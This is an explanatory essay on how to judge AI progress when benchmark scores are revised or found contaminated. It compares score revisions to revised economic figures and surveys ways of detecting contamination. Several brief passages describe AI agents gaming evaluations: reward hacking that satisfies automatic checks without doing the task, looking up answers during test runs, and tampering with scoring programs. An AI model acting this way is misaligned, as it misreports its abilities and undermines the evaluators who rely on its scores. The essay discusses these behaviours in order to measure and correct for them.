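# Judging AI progress when benchmark scores are later revised or found contaminated

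## Benchmark scores and revised economic figures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The items may be exam questions, programming tasks or mathematical problems, and the result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of items a model got right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and forecasters use them to draw trend lines. Some developers have also tied safety measures to the abilities that benchmarks are meant to detect. Scores can later change without any change to the model, because people find errors in the reference answers or replace the test with a longer one. A model that scored 80% in the spring may therefore score 83% in the autumn.

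Economists have dealt with the same problem for much longer. A government's first estimate of economic growth uses partial information, and statisticians may keep correcting it for decades. A forecast that looked good against the first estimate can look bad against the corrected one, so economists keep the old figures alongside the new, each labeled with its date. Whether AI researchers can adopt this practice depends on how similar benchmark scores are to economic figures, which depends on how people produce them.

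### How a benchmark score is made

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. Its maintainers write the questions and an answer key, which contains the reference answers or, for programming questions, the automatic tests that decide whether a response is correct. A scoring program gives each question to the model, extracts the answer from the response and checks it against the key. If 400 answers match, the maintainers publish a score of 80%, and this first published score is called the first release.

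Suppose a reader finds that the key is wrong for 25 of the questions, and the maintainers remove them. The model had answered 20 of those correctly but was marked wrong, and it was marked right on the other 5 because it made the same mistake as the key. It now has 395 out of 475, or 83.2%. The revision, which is the later published value minus the first published value for the same model, is +3.2 points. Errors in the scoring program can also lead to revisions. If the program had been rejecting "0.5" where the key had "1/2", fixing it would raise the score again, and the maintainers could calculate the new score from the stored responses without rerunning the model.

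Benchmarks for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results, have more parts that can change. A well-documented example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which its statistical analysis predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, describes the procedure. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. To set a task's length, METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

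A language model by itself only produces text, so METR combines it with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. Staff choose and adjust the scaffold using a small separate set of tasks. They then launch six runs of every task in the main set, because success depends partly on luck. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks turn out to need repair during the runs. Afterwards, reviewers look at runs flagged for reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the automatic check without properly doing the task, and change the score where they think it necessary. After this review, METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses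 50%.

So a time horizon depends on the tasks, their lengths, the automatic checks, the scaffold, chance variation between runs, some human judgement and a statistical model. METR changed several of these during 2026. In January METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It attributed most of the resulting change in scores to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and a smaller share to new software for running the tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, already described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed so many tasks that the set could hardly be used to tell them apart. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published further results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).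 For this round, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than any in the original set.

Scores can also change without any change to the runs. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR (2026) explained the mistake in a note later that month and tested other changes on the same data. In one, the researcher capped task lengths at eight hours because several of the longer estimates were probably too high. That alone lowered the recent models' time horizons by 10 to 15%.

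Correcting an answer key or using a better curve requires only the stored runs, but new tasks and new scaffolds require fresh runs, which are possible only while somebody can still get access to the model. Contamination, where test items were in a model's training data, does not fit this scheme, because the published score may never be revised even though readers have reason to stop believing it.

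### How economic figures are revised

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the total value of what a country produces in a period. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from surveys and company accounts, which arrive slowly. According to *Forecasting with Real-Time Data Vintages* (Croushore, 2010), the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics publishes its first figure for a quarter in the month after the quarter ends. It revises the figure in each of the next two months as its samples become more complete. Much more accurate figures come later, when firms have filed their annual reports. Every five to ten years, statisticians make a larger revision, in which they may change their methods or the year whose prices they use to adjust for inflation. Economists call this a "benchmark revision", a term unrelated to AI benchmarks.

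Agencies publish economic figures before they have complete data because central banks have to set interest rates, and firms and households have to make plans, in the meantime. A full economic census every year would cost too much. Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, therefore treats revisions as unavoidable, not as grounds for criticising the agencies.

The corrections can be large, and they do not necessarily cancel out over several years. In Croushore's British example, the figure for average annual growth over the first half of the 1990s was 0.9% in early 1995 but 1.4% by September 1998. Compounded over five years, that is the difference between total growth of 4.6% and 7.2%. A forecaster in 1995 who expected the second half of the decade to resemble the first would have started from the lower figure, however skilled they were.

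An economic figure can be revised no matter how old it is. In July 1973 the American government announced that consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, had grown by 0.8% in the second quarter. A month later it revised the figure to 0.4%. By July 1982 the official figure was a fall of 1.3%, and in December 2003 it was a fall of 0.2%.

### The vintage table

Economists keep track of this by giving every figure two dates, the period it describes and the day on which somebody could have looked it up. The table below, taken from a larger one in Croushore's survey, shows American output in billions of dollars, adjusted for inflation.

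| Quarter measured | Looked up November 1965 | Looked up February 1966 | Looked up May 1966 | Looked up February 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 1965 | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 | 3,214.1 |
| October–December 1965 | – | 621.7 | 624.4 | 3,291.8 |
| January–March 1966 | – | – | 633.8 | 3,372.3 |

Each column is a vintage, the whole set of figures as it stood on a given date. Each row shows the successive figures for one quarter. The figure for the third quarter of 1965 was first published as 609.1 and was revised to 613.0 three months later. The first releases (609.1, 621.7 and 633.8) lie along the diagonal, at the bottom of the first three columns. For someone who made a forecast or a decision in February 1966, the real-time data are the February 1966 column. The latest-available data are the last column, which changes each time the agency adds a new one.

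Most of the increase to 3,214.1 comes from stating the same output in the prices of a later year, not from output that the early statisticians missed. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, also point out that the American headline series switched in the early 1990s from gross national product to gross domestic product, a slightly different quantity. The figures within a single row therefore do not always measure the same thing.

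Comparing figures from different columns can count a revision as growth. Growth between the third and fourth quarters of 1965 was 1.4% in the February 1966 vintage, 1.9% in the May vintage and 2.4% in the 2008 vintage. Somebody who collected first releases as they came out would have divided 621.7 by 609.1 and got 2.1%, which matches none of the three. Of the $12.6 billion of apparent growth, $3.9 billion was only the correction to the earlier quarter.

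For a long time most economists used only the last column, and Croushore and Stark, then both at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, built their data set because this practice distorted research on forecasting. An economist would test a new forecasting model on past years, using the revised figures in the current database, and compare its errors with those of people who had made their forecasts at the time. The comparison was unfair because the new model used corrections that came years later. The best-known example is the American index of leading indicators, a composite meant to give early warning of recessions. In 1991 the economists Diebold and Rudebusch showed that it performed much worse on the figures available at the time than on the revised ones. Part of the reason, according to Croushore, was that the method behind the index had changed after the index failed to predict recessions.

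The Philadelphia data set is a collection of snapshots, or vintages, one for the middle of each quarter since November 1965. The snapshots are from mid-quarter because that is when participants in a regular survey of professional forecasters make their predictions. The vintage for 15 August 1968, for example, contains series running from early 1947 to the second quarter of 1968, as published at the time. Compiling the data set had taken eight years by the time Croushore and Stark described it, although the job was in principle only to type old figures into spreadsheets. It took so long largely because the old publications often included a revised figure without a note of when it had become available.

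### The same table for AI models

For AI the rows become models and the columns remain look-up dates. Here are METR's time horizons for two models from the company Anthropic.

| Model measured | Looked up late December 2025 | Looked up late February 2026 | Looked up late March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | about 4.9 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 14.5 h | 11 h 59 min |

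The layout is the same as before, with first releases on the diagonal and revisions to the right. Filling in the table takes some of the same searching. METR's page keeps its original series next to the current one and has a dated log of updates, but the entry for 3 March records the correction without the figures it replaced. The February value for Opus 4.6 is still available in secondhand reports such as Blockchain.News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026). The last value for Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took it from METR's data file in October. It belongs in the March column because METR's log lists no correction between March and October.

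The rows are less regular than an economist's, because each quarter's economic figure arrives on schedule, whereas METR has limited staff, skips some models and may publish a result long after a model's release. An empty cell can therefore mean that the model did not exist yet or that nobody had finished measuring it. Each cell also needs a note of the scaffold and the task-set version, because two laboratories can test the same model on the same benchmark in the same week and get different scores. It should include a margin of error too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the revision is small compared with that range.

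Still, the choice of column matters. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts on 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon on record was Opus 4.5's, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Two weeks later METR revised that figure to 5 hours 20 minutes. Her real-time data include the original figure, even if the revised one is more accurate.

Or suppose that a developer had set a safety threshold at a time horizon of 13 hours (an invented figure) and had said it would add safeguards or stop when a model reached it. Opus 4.6 is above the threshold in the late February figures and below it in the late March ones. Someone judging whether the developer acted reasonably in February has to look at the February column. To decide whether the model needs the safeguards today, they would want the newest column, though they may suspect that a better one is still to come. The right column is harder to pick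 for a researcher estimating how fast models improve, or a judge deciding who won a bet on next year's score, because the newest figures may come from a different test than the one people had in mind at the start.

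## Kinds of revision: new information, removed error, changed definition

METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and lowered it in March. Whether it made sense for a reader to discount the February figure before the correction depends on how METR arrived at it. A first release may be off in a predictable way, in which case readers can improve on it immediately, or it may already be the best guess anyone could make, even if the later revision is large. Economists tell the two apart by looking at past revisions.

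### Noise and news

Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, described two pure cases. In the noise case, the first release is the truth plus a mistake:

first release = truth + error

The error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the truth, so a high true value is no more likely than a low one to come with a positive error. In the news case, the first release is a good forecast of the truth:

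truth = first release + surprise

The surprise also averages zero, but it is uncorrelated with the first release and with anything else the agency knew at the time.

The two equations differ only in their conditions about correlation, but those conditions change how to read a first release. If the revision is noise, the first release contains the error, so an unusually high first figure is probably high partly because the error was positive, and the reader should expect it to come down. If the revision is news, a high first figure is as likely to go up as down.

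A revision based on new data can be either news or noise, depending on how the agency made its first estimate. Croushore gives the example of an agency whose incomplete survey implies that output grew by 1.2%. If the agency publishes 1.2%, the later survey returns remove sampling error, which is noise. The agency could instead average that figure with the 2.5% implied by growth in employment and productivity and the 0.8% growth in national income, and publish 1.5%. If those weights have worked well in the past, 1.5% is the best available forecast, and the revision prompted by the same late returns is news.

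### Two tests on invented scores

Suppose for now that the final figure is the truth. The revision equals minus the error under noise, and the surprise under news. The tests fit one straight line to the revisions against the first release and another against the final value. Each line's slope is the covariance of the revision and the variable on the horizontal axis, divided by that variable's variance.

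Under noise, the covariance of the revision with the first release is minus the variance of the error, because the truth and the error are uncorrelated. The four slopes are therefore:

| | Revision against first release | Revision against final value |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | −var(error) / [var(truth) + var(error)] | 0 |
| News | 0 | var(surprise) / [var(first release) + var(surprise)] |

Here are invented benchmark scores, in percent, for six models. The news columns contain the same pairs of scores as the noise columns, with the first and final values swapped.

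| Model | Noise: first | Noise: final | Revision | News: first | News: final | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 42 | −6 | 42 | 48 | +6 |
| B | 39 | 48 | +9 | 48 | 39 | −9 |
| C | 57 | 54 | −3 | 54 | 57 | +3 |
| D | 69 | 66 | −3 | 66 | 69 | +3 |
| E | 63 | 72 | +9 | 72 | 63 | −9 |
| F | 84 | 78 | −6 | 78 | 84 | +6 |

Every column of scores averages 60. In the noise columns, the first releases differ from that average by −12, −21, −3, +9, +3 and +24. Multiplying each difference by that model's revision and adding the products gives −252. The squared differences add up to 1,260, so the slope of the revisions against the first releases is −252/1,260, or −0.2. The same calculation with the final values gives a slope of zero. In the news columns, the slope is zero against the first release and +0.2 against the final value.

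A reader who knew from earlier revisions that the slope was −0.2 could use it to predict a correction before it came out. Model F first scored 84, which is 24 points above average, so the reader would expect a revision of −4.8 and guess 79.2. The final score was 78. The adjustment moves C slightly the wrong way, but it cuts the total squared error over all six models by a fifth. It gives the first release a weight of 0.8 and the average a weight of 0.2. *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* (Clements and Galvão, 2019) derives the same kind of weight for economic series, but puts the rest of the weight on a forecast from earlier periods. In the news columns, the best estimate is the first release without any adjustment.

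Another, cruder check is to compare the spread of the scores before and after revision. Forecasts vary less than the things they forecast, so revision increases the spread under news and decreases it under noise. The standard deviation falls from 15.9 to 14.2 in the noise columns and rises by the same amount in the news columns.

Six models are too few to be convincing. The slope of −0.2 has a standard error of 0.2, so it can't be distinguished statistically from zero, and neither can the slope of +0.2. A clear result would take about twenty models with the same pattern. Under Clements and Galvão's rule for reading the tests, if a zero slope is rejected in only one of the regressions, the revisions look like news or like noise, depending on which regression it is. If it is rejected in both, neither the news model nor the noise model fits. If it is rejected in neither, as here, the tests are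 inconclusive.

### What economists found

Mankiw and Shapiro applied the tests to American gross national product from 1976 to 1982. For each quarter they had five estimates of growth, from one made 15 days before the quarter ended to the figure as it stood in February 1985. The revisions were large. If the estimate made 15 days after the quarter showed no growth, one could be only 80% confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8% and +2.8% at an annual rate. But the revisions were close to unpredictable, since they were unrelated to the earlier estimates, interest rates or share prices, and clearly related to the later estimates. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the final ones, which is also what news would produce.

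Walsh had reached much the same conclusion in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Economic Review* in 1985, using one more year of data. His regressions imply that the revision to the earliest estimate rose by 0.08 points for each extra point of that estimate (standard error 0.10) and by 0.27 points for each extra point of the final figure (standard error 0.07). This is very close to the news pattern in the invented table. However, he found that the estimate published 45 days after the quarter left out information the agency already had, even though it passed the simple test. When it was a point higher than the 15-day estimate, the final figure tended to be about 1.1 points higher still. Mankiw and Shapiro ran a similar regression and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

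The result was the opposite for the money stock, the series for which Mankiw, Runkle and Shapiro devised the pair of tests in 1984. Walsh reports that they could reject the idea that the preliminary figures were good forecasts, but not the idea that these figures were the final ones plus unrelated error. Mankiw and Shapiro suggested an explanation. Staff at the agency that estimates national output use their judgement to adjust the figures before release. The Federal Reserve may be reluctant to do the same, because it both measures the money stock and tries to control it.

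Later work covered more series and found that revisions often did not fit neatly into either category. Clements and Galvão cite a comparison of 25 American series in which revisions to nine looked like news and revisions to seven looked like noise. The other nine fit neither description or gave no clear answer. *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved* (Aruoba, 2008) found that revisions to major American series did not average zero, were large compared with the series themselves, and were predictable from what was known at the first announcement. The nonzero average is a problem for both pure models, which assume that the errors or surprises cancel out.

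Patterns in revisions are easier to find afterwards than to use at the time. Croushore counted only a few papers that had forecast revisions using the data then available, and he points out that some of the apparent bias may come from later changes of definition, which nobody could have predicted. Patterns can also disappear. After researchers found that revisions to American industrial production were predictable, the Federal Reserve changed how it compiled the figures, and the revisions stopped being predictable. Fernandez and Swanson (2009), in *Real-Time Datasets Really Do Make a Difference*, found that early money figures behaved like good forecasts and early output figures did not, the reverse of the 1980s results.

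Economists still use these ideas. In *How Data Revisions and Uncertainty Affect Monetary Policy* (2026), Lubik and Titcomb calculate that first releases since 1965 have understated annualised American GDP growth by 0.45 points on average. They describe inflation revisions as close to ordinary measurement error because their average is near zero, but that doesn't distinguish noise from news, since both average zero. Payroll revisions, by contrast, tend to come in clusters that go in the same direction. In the Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026), Pinheiro and Quinlan confirm that past annual payroll revisions still help predict later ones.

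Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, regresses past revisions of four American inflation series on their first releases, with a separate constant for each month of the year. He uses the result to turn a forecast of the next first release into a range for the figure published later. When he gave more weight to recent data, the ranges contained the later figure in 124 of 134 cases. A more complex statistical model did equally well, but its ranges were about 50% wider.

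### Changed definitions

Sometimes the publisher changes what the figure measures. Mankiw and Shapiro imagine the American statistical agency deciding to count homemakers' work in national output. Every past figure would rise, but the increase would neither correct an error nor add information about the old quantity. The old and new figures would measure different things, so there would be no single true value to use in both equations.

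The AI equivalent might be a benchmark that gave each model one attempt per question and now gives credit if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that scored 60% might now score 75%. One could still regress each model's change in score on its first-release score, but the slope would mean very little. Scores would barely change for models that could solve almost nothing or almost everything, and would change a lot for models in the middle. The slope could therefore be positive or negative depending on which models were in the table.

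Mankiw and Shapiro avoided this problem by using a series in which the agency had restated its early estimates under the later definitions. But when they extended the data back to 1968, across two redefinitions, some of the tests rejected the news model, and they suspected the restatement was the cause. Where nobody has restated the old figures, a series made up only of first releases has a break wherever the definition changed. Fernandez and Swanson call this a "definitional break" and think it explains why forecasts of the money stock were more accurate with the latest data than with first releases. For prices, where definitions had mattered less, first releases gave better forecasts.

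Revisions often combine a new definition with better data. *What Can We Learn from Comprehensive Data Revisions for Forecasting Inflation?* (Siklos, 2008) notes that the large revisions to the American national accounts every five years do both, and considers a mixture of news and noise more likely than either alone. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) proposes testing forecasting software without treating any release as the final truth. The software has to predict the figure in force a fixed time after first publication, 180 days by default, and the tester records changes of definition separately.

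### Sorting the corrections to AI scores

Chance variation between runs is the closest thing in AI to pure noise. If a laboratory runs a model once on each item and publishes the raw percentage, that score is the true value plus an error, because it hasn't been adjusted toward what anyone expected. If the laboratory later averages ten runs, most of that error goes away.

A faulty answer key also puts an error into the first release, but not the kind in the formula. Faulty keys usually lower scores, and they lower strong models' scores more because those models have more correct answers that can be marked wrong. Suppose that the key is wrong for 10% of the questions and that no model ever gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model with a true score of 90% then gets about 81%, and one with a true score of 30% gets 27%. Anyone who knew about the faulty 10% could have predicted every revision,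 here +9 and +3 points. The revisions rise with both the first release (a slope of 0.11) and the final value (a slope of 0.10), so with enough models, a test would reject both pure cases.

Contamination usually raises scores, because a model may have memorized answers from its training data. The size of the effect depends on what each developer trained on, so there is no reason to expect it to average out across models. METR's March 2026 correction to its curve-fitting doesn't fit the noise formula either, although it did remove an error. The correction mattered for recent models, which had the longest time horizons, so the error was probably related to the true time horizons.

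Revisions that count as news, meaning that nobody could have predicted their direction, are harder to find because few people publish a benchmark score as a forecast. METR's estimates of task lengths come closest, since they are in effect forecasts of what proper timings would show. If the estimates are good, replacing them with real timings will produce news. But METR already thought that several of its longer estimates were probably too high. If it was right, better timings would tend to lower those estimates, and a revision that predictable would not be news.

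A single correction can also combine several kinds of revision, as the annual revision of American payroll figures does. According to *Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker, 2026), the monthly estimate adds a survey of existing workplaces to a model's forecast of the jobs gained or lost when workplaces open and close. In 2025 that forecast accounted for more than 70% of the private-sector job growth in the monthly releases. The annual revision, which relies mainly on unemployment insurance records, therefore removes sampling error from the survey and forecasting error from the model's part of the estimate. In some years it also changes which jobs count.

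METR's January 2026 update similarly combined new tasks, chance variation between runs and new software. How to classify the new tasks depends on what the time horizon is meant to measure. If it measures performance on METR's original 170 tasks, the larger set is a new definition. If it measures performance on software tasks in general, both sets are samples, and the larger one should have less sampling error. But METR also raised the share of very long tasks, so the new set is not just a bigger sample of the same kind. The open-ended tasks METR added later in the year look more like a change of definition.

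METR could separate some of these effects by scoring the new runs on the original 170 tasks alone. Any difference from the old scores would come from the software, chance or repairs to the old tasks, and the rest of the change would come from the new tasks. Economists can rarely separate effects this way because they can't rerun a past period, such as the third quarter of 1965.

The strong upward trend in AI scores also complicates running the two regressions across models. National output has a similar trend, which is why Mankiw and Shapiro used growth rates instead of levels. If newer models have both higher scores and larger corrections, perhaps because their developers ran them with newer software, the slope will partly reflect when each model came out.

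### Whether the revised figure is closer to the truth

People who cite a corrected score usually assume that it is closer to the truth than the original, which is true for every model when the correction removes all of the error. Removing only some of the error, as averaging more runs does, makes scores more accurate on average but can make an individual score less accurate. For example, a model whose true success rate is 60% might score exactly 60% on its first run by luck and then average 59% over ten.

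Partial corrections are riskier when errors had been cancelling out. Suppose a model scores 400 out of 500, but because of errors in the answer key, 10 of its correct answers were marked wrong and 10 of its wrong answers were marked correct. Its score of 80% is still accurate. If the developer rechecks only the questions marked wrong, it will find the first 10 errors and raise the score to 82%, which is less accurate even though the benchmark now has fewer errors.

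A newer figure isn't always more accurate, even when the revision reflects new information. If the 2003 figure for American consumer spending in the second quarter of 1973 is right, the first release was off by 1 point, but the figure published in July 1982 was off by 1.1 points. Croushore records that the statisticians had produced the 1982 figure by correcting an error in their previous one. This doesn't mean they were wrong to revise, given what they knew, and some of the later changes came from new methods.

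When a definition changes, a claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies which quantity it refers to. A time horizon measured on a task set with more long tasks may be a better guide to whether a model can do a day's work. But it may be a worse estimate of what the same model would have scored on the original tasks, which is the number needed to check a forecast made when those were the only tasks.

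## Contamination: test material in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items, their solutions, or close variants of them. The model's score then overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same kind. Correcting for this would be a revision like any other, usually downward. But hardly anyone publishes such revisions, because calculating them takes information that outsiders don't have.

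### What counts as contamination

The simplest case is a verbatim copy of test material. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, discussion forums and datasets built from other datasets, where developers collect training text. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak this way. Paraphrases and translations also reveal the answers, but they are harder to find with a text search.

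Near-equivalents are even harder to find. A training set might contain a documented Python function that flattens a list of lists, while the test asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The wording and the code differ, but the problem is the same. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, and it calls training on such examples "soft" contamination.

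A model can also find the answer during the test. An agent asked to fix a bug may discover the fix in the code's version history, or find the whole benchmark online with its answers. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) includes this in a classification based on which safeguards fail. Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test private only stops copies and rewordings of its items from getting into training data. It doesn't help if the questions came from public documents that the model trained on, if the model is asked to predict something that had already happened when its training ended, or if the questions follow a familiar pattern. It also doesn't stop an agent from looking up answers during a run, which somebody can only detect by reading the record of that run. The paper treats tampering with the scoring program as a separate problem, because it changes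 how an answer is marked without revealing the right answer.

Practice on similar tasks isn't contamination if it improves the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure. A model that has worked through thousands of programming exercises should program better and score higher. Such practice can be hard to distinguish from training on near-equivalents of the test items, but a second test of the same skill helps. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for training that raises scores across one benchmark, including on items with no duplicates in the training data, but not on related benchmarks.

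Saturation, where the leading models score too close together for a benchmark to separate them, can happen without any contamination. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, keep the two apart in a formula for how well an item distinguishes between the best models:

discriminating power = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when an item is about as hard as the best models can solve, and lower when it is much easier or harder. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and covers both leaked items and items that developers have optimized for. An easy item that every model solves without prior exposure scores low on the first factor, and a leaked item of the right difficulty scores low on the second.

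### A simple model of the effect

Let s be the clean score, which the model would have earned without contamination. Let k be the share of items it saw in training, and r the chance that seeing an item turns a failure into a success. The model would have failed a share 1 − s of the items. It saw k of those, and seeing them rescued a fraction r, so:

observed score = s + k·r·(1 − s)

Here are three invented models with the same observed score.

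| Model | Clean score (s) | Share of items seen (k) | Chance of rescue (r) | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 0% | – | 70% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 50% | 70% |

For model A, the calculation is 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70. On new questions of the same difficulty, B would beat A by 10 points and C by 20 points. Solving the formula for the clean score gives (observed − k·r)/(1 − k·r), so a reader needs to know k·r as well as the 70% score to tell the models apart.

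Equal contamination makes the gaps between models look smaller, because weaker models have more failures that it can turn into correct answers. If k·r is 0.25 for every model, a clean score of 20% becomes 40%, while a clean score of 90% becomes only 92.5%. But if newer models have seen more of the benchmark, contamination can make progress look faster. If an uncontaminated older model scored 50% and was followed by model A, the gain would appear to be 20 points when it was really 10.

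The formula assumes that the test items seen in training are no easier or harder than the rest, that seeing an item never hurts performance on that item, and that it doesn't affect performance on the others. Experiments on the open model Olmo 3 contradict the last assumption.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, devised a way to measure r using questions whose answers nobody could work out. Each of 2,048 small database or Python tasks had four possible values, and an arbitrary private list determined which was correct. Singh used two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and type of task, he trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Every task could therefore be tested with and without exposure to its answer, at exactly the same difficulty.

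Without exposure, the models got about 25% right, which is what guessing would give. With exposure, they got between 28.1% and 35.7%. Since k is 1 for the exposed tasks, r is between 4% and 14%, even though the training data contained each answer 64 times. Rewording the tasks barely changed the effect, but changing the names and structures in them reduced the average gain from 6.3 to 4.1 points. Gemma gained more than Mistral on the database tasks and less on the Python ones, so there is no standard amount to subtract from a contaminated score. The answers were arbitrary facts, and a worked solution to a mathematics problem might help a model much more.

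### Detection methods and their blind spots

The most direct check for contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, that were similar to the old ones in number of steps and size of answer. When people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. Other people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so if a model scored lower on GSM1k, harder questions were unlikely to be the reason.

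The worst models scored 8% lower on the new test, and scores dropped consistently across the Phi and Mistral families. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word also tended to drop further. The leading models of the time barely dropped, and the researchers leaned towards the explanation that these models could solve school arithmetic whether or not they had seen the problems. The formula also supports this explanation, because a model with a clean score of 95% can gain at most 5 points. But a new test that closely imitates the old one can't measure what a model has learned about the old test's style.

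An easier way to check for contamination is to split an existing benchmark by date. A model's training data contains nothing from after its training cutoff, so the model can't have seen later items. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) applies this to 1,055 dated programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each dropped suddenly at the model's own cutoff but not at the other's, so a general change in difficulty is an unlikely explanation. *InteractBench* (2026) reports no sudden drop for newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on another set of programming problems. But each point on its curves averages all the problems from a given year onwards, so a modest drop would be hard to see.

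A model may be contaminated even if its scores clearly don't drop after its training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But when the researchers blanked out phrases in abstracts and asked models to fill them in, all six models tested did worse on abstracts from after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 5.3 points. Rewriting the LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions also removed the drop on that benchmark. Comparing scores before and after the cutoff therefore detects memory of particular wording, but can miss what a model learned from the same material in other ways.

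Other methods check a model's output for signs of memorization. A researcher can give the model half of a test question and ask for the rest, or hide part of an item and ask the model to guess it, as in TS-Guessing, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) surveys. An exact match on a long, unusual text is strong evidence of contamination. But a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it, and Singh points out that a model that can recite an item might have answered it correctly even if it had never seen it.

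If the model's internal probabilities are available, a researcher can also check whether they are suspiciously high for the test text. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) warns that this signal may be much less informative for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, later training on human preferences can erase the signal.

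Benchmark maintainers can prepare for contamination by putting a marker, a unique string of characters, in their files. According to *BetterBench* (2024), developers can search for the marker and leave the files out of their training data, and maintainers can check whether a model reproduces it. As an alternative, it suggests encrypting the test files and publishing the key, which stops automatic collection but not a determined developer. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that markers also depend on developers, since they only keep data out if developers act on them. A paraphrase or a copy on a forum probably won't include the marker. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes rewording the questions so that their word choices carry a statistical pattern, which can leave a trace in a model trained on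 them. It tested this idea on models with only a billion parameters.

### Corrected answers as a trap

Correcting an answer key can also expose memorization. If the old key lists B but the right answer is C, a model that memorized the key will lose a point when the maintainers correct it, while a model that worked out the answer will gain one.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for such a test, although it mainly concerns faulty labels. In the benchmark, a model chooses which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "field" means farmland or a place with oil under it. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 suspicious labels, changed 211 and removed 56 items, leaving 4,861 items. The researchers then scored the same stored answers under the original key, a key from 2022 and their own.

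| System | Original key | 2022 key | 2026 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

Moving from the 2022 key to the 2026 key turned 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and only 5 from right to wrong. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 hadn't memorized the old key, because the researchers sent a label to the lexicographers only if at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with it. If GPT-5.5 had memorized a wrong label, it would have agreed with that label, and nobody would have reviewed it.

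Claude Fable 5 is a better test, since it came out after the researchers had made their selection. The 2026 correction changed 177 of its answers from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong, so it clearly wasn't reproducing the 2022 key on most of the corrected items. (Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the 6% of answers that Fable's safety filter blocked.) SANDWiCH, a specialized system trained on labeled text, scored lower after each correction. Memorizing the original key would produce this pattern, but so would learning from other text with the same labeling mistakes. The 2026 correction can't be used to detect memorization on the 96% of items whose labels stayed the same, because a memorized right answer to those items is still marked right.

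### Near-equivalents in Olmo 3's training data

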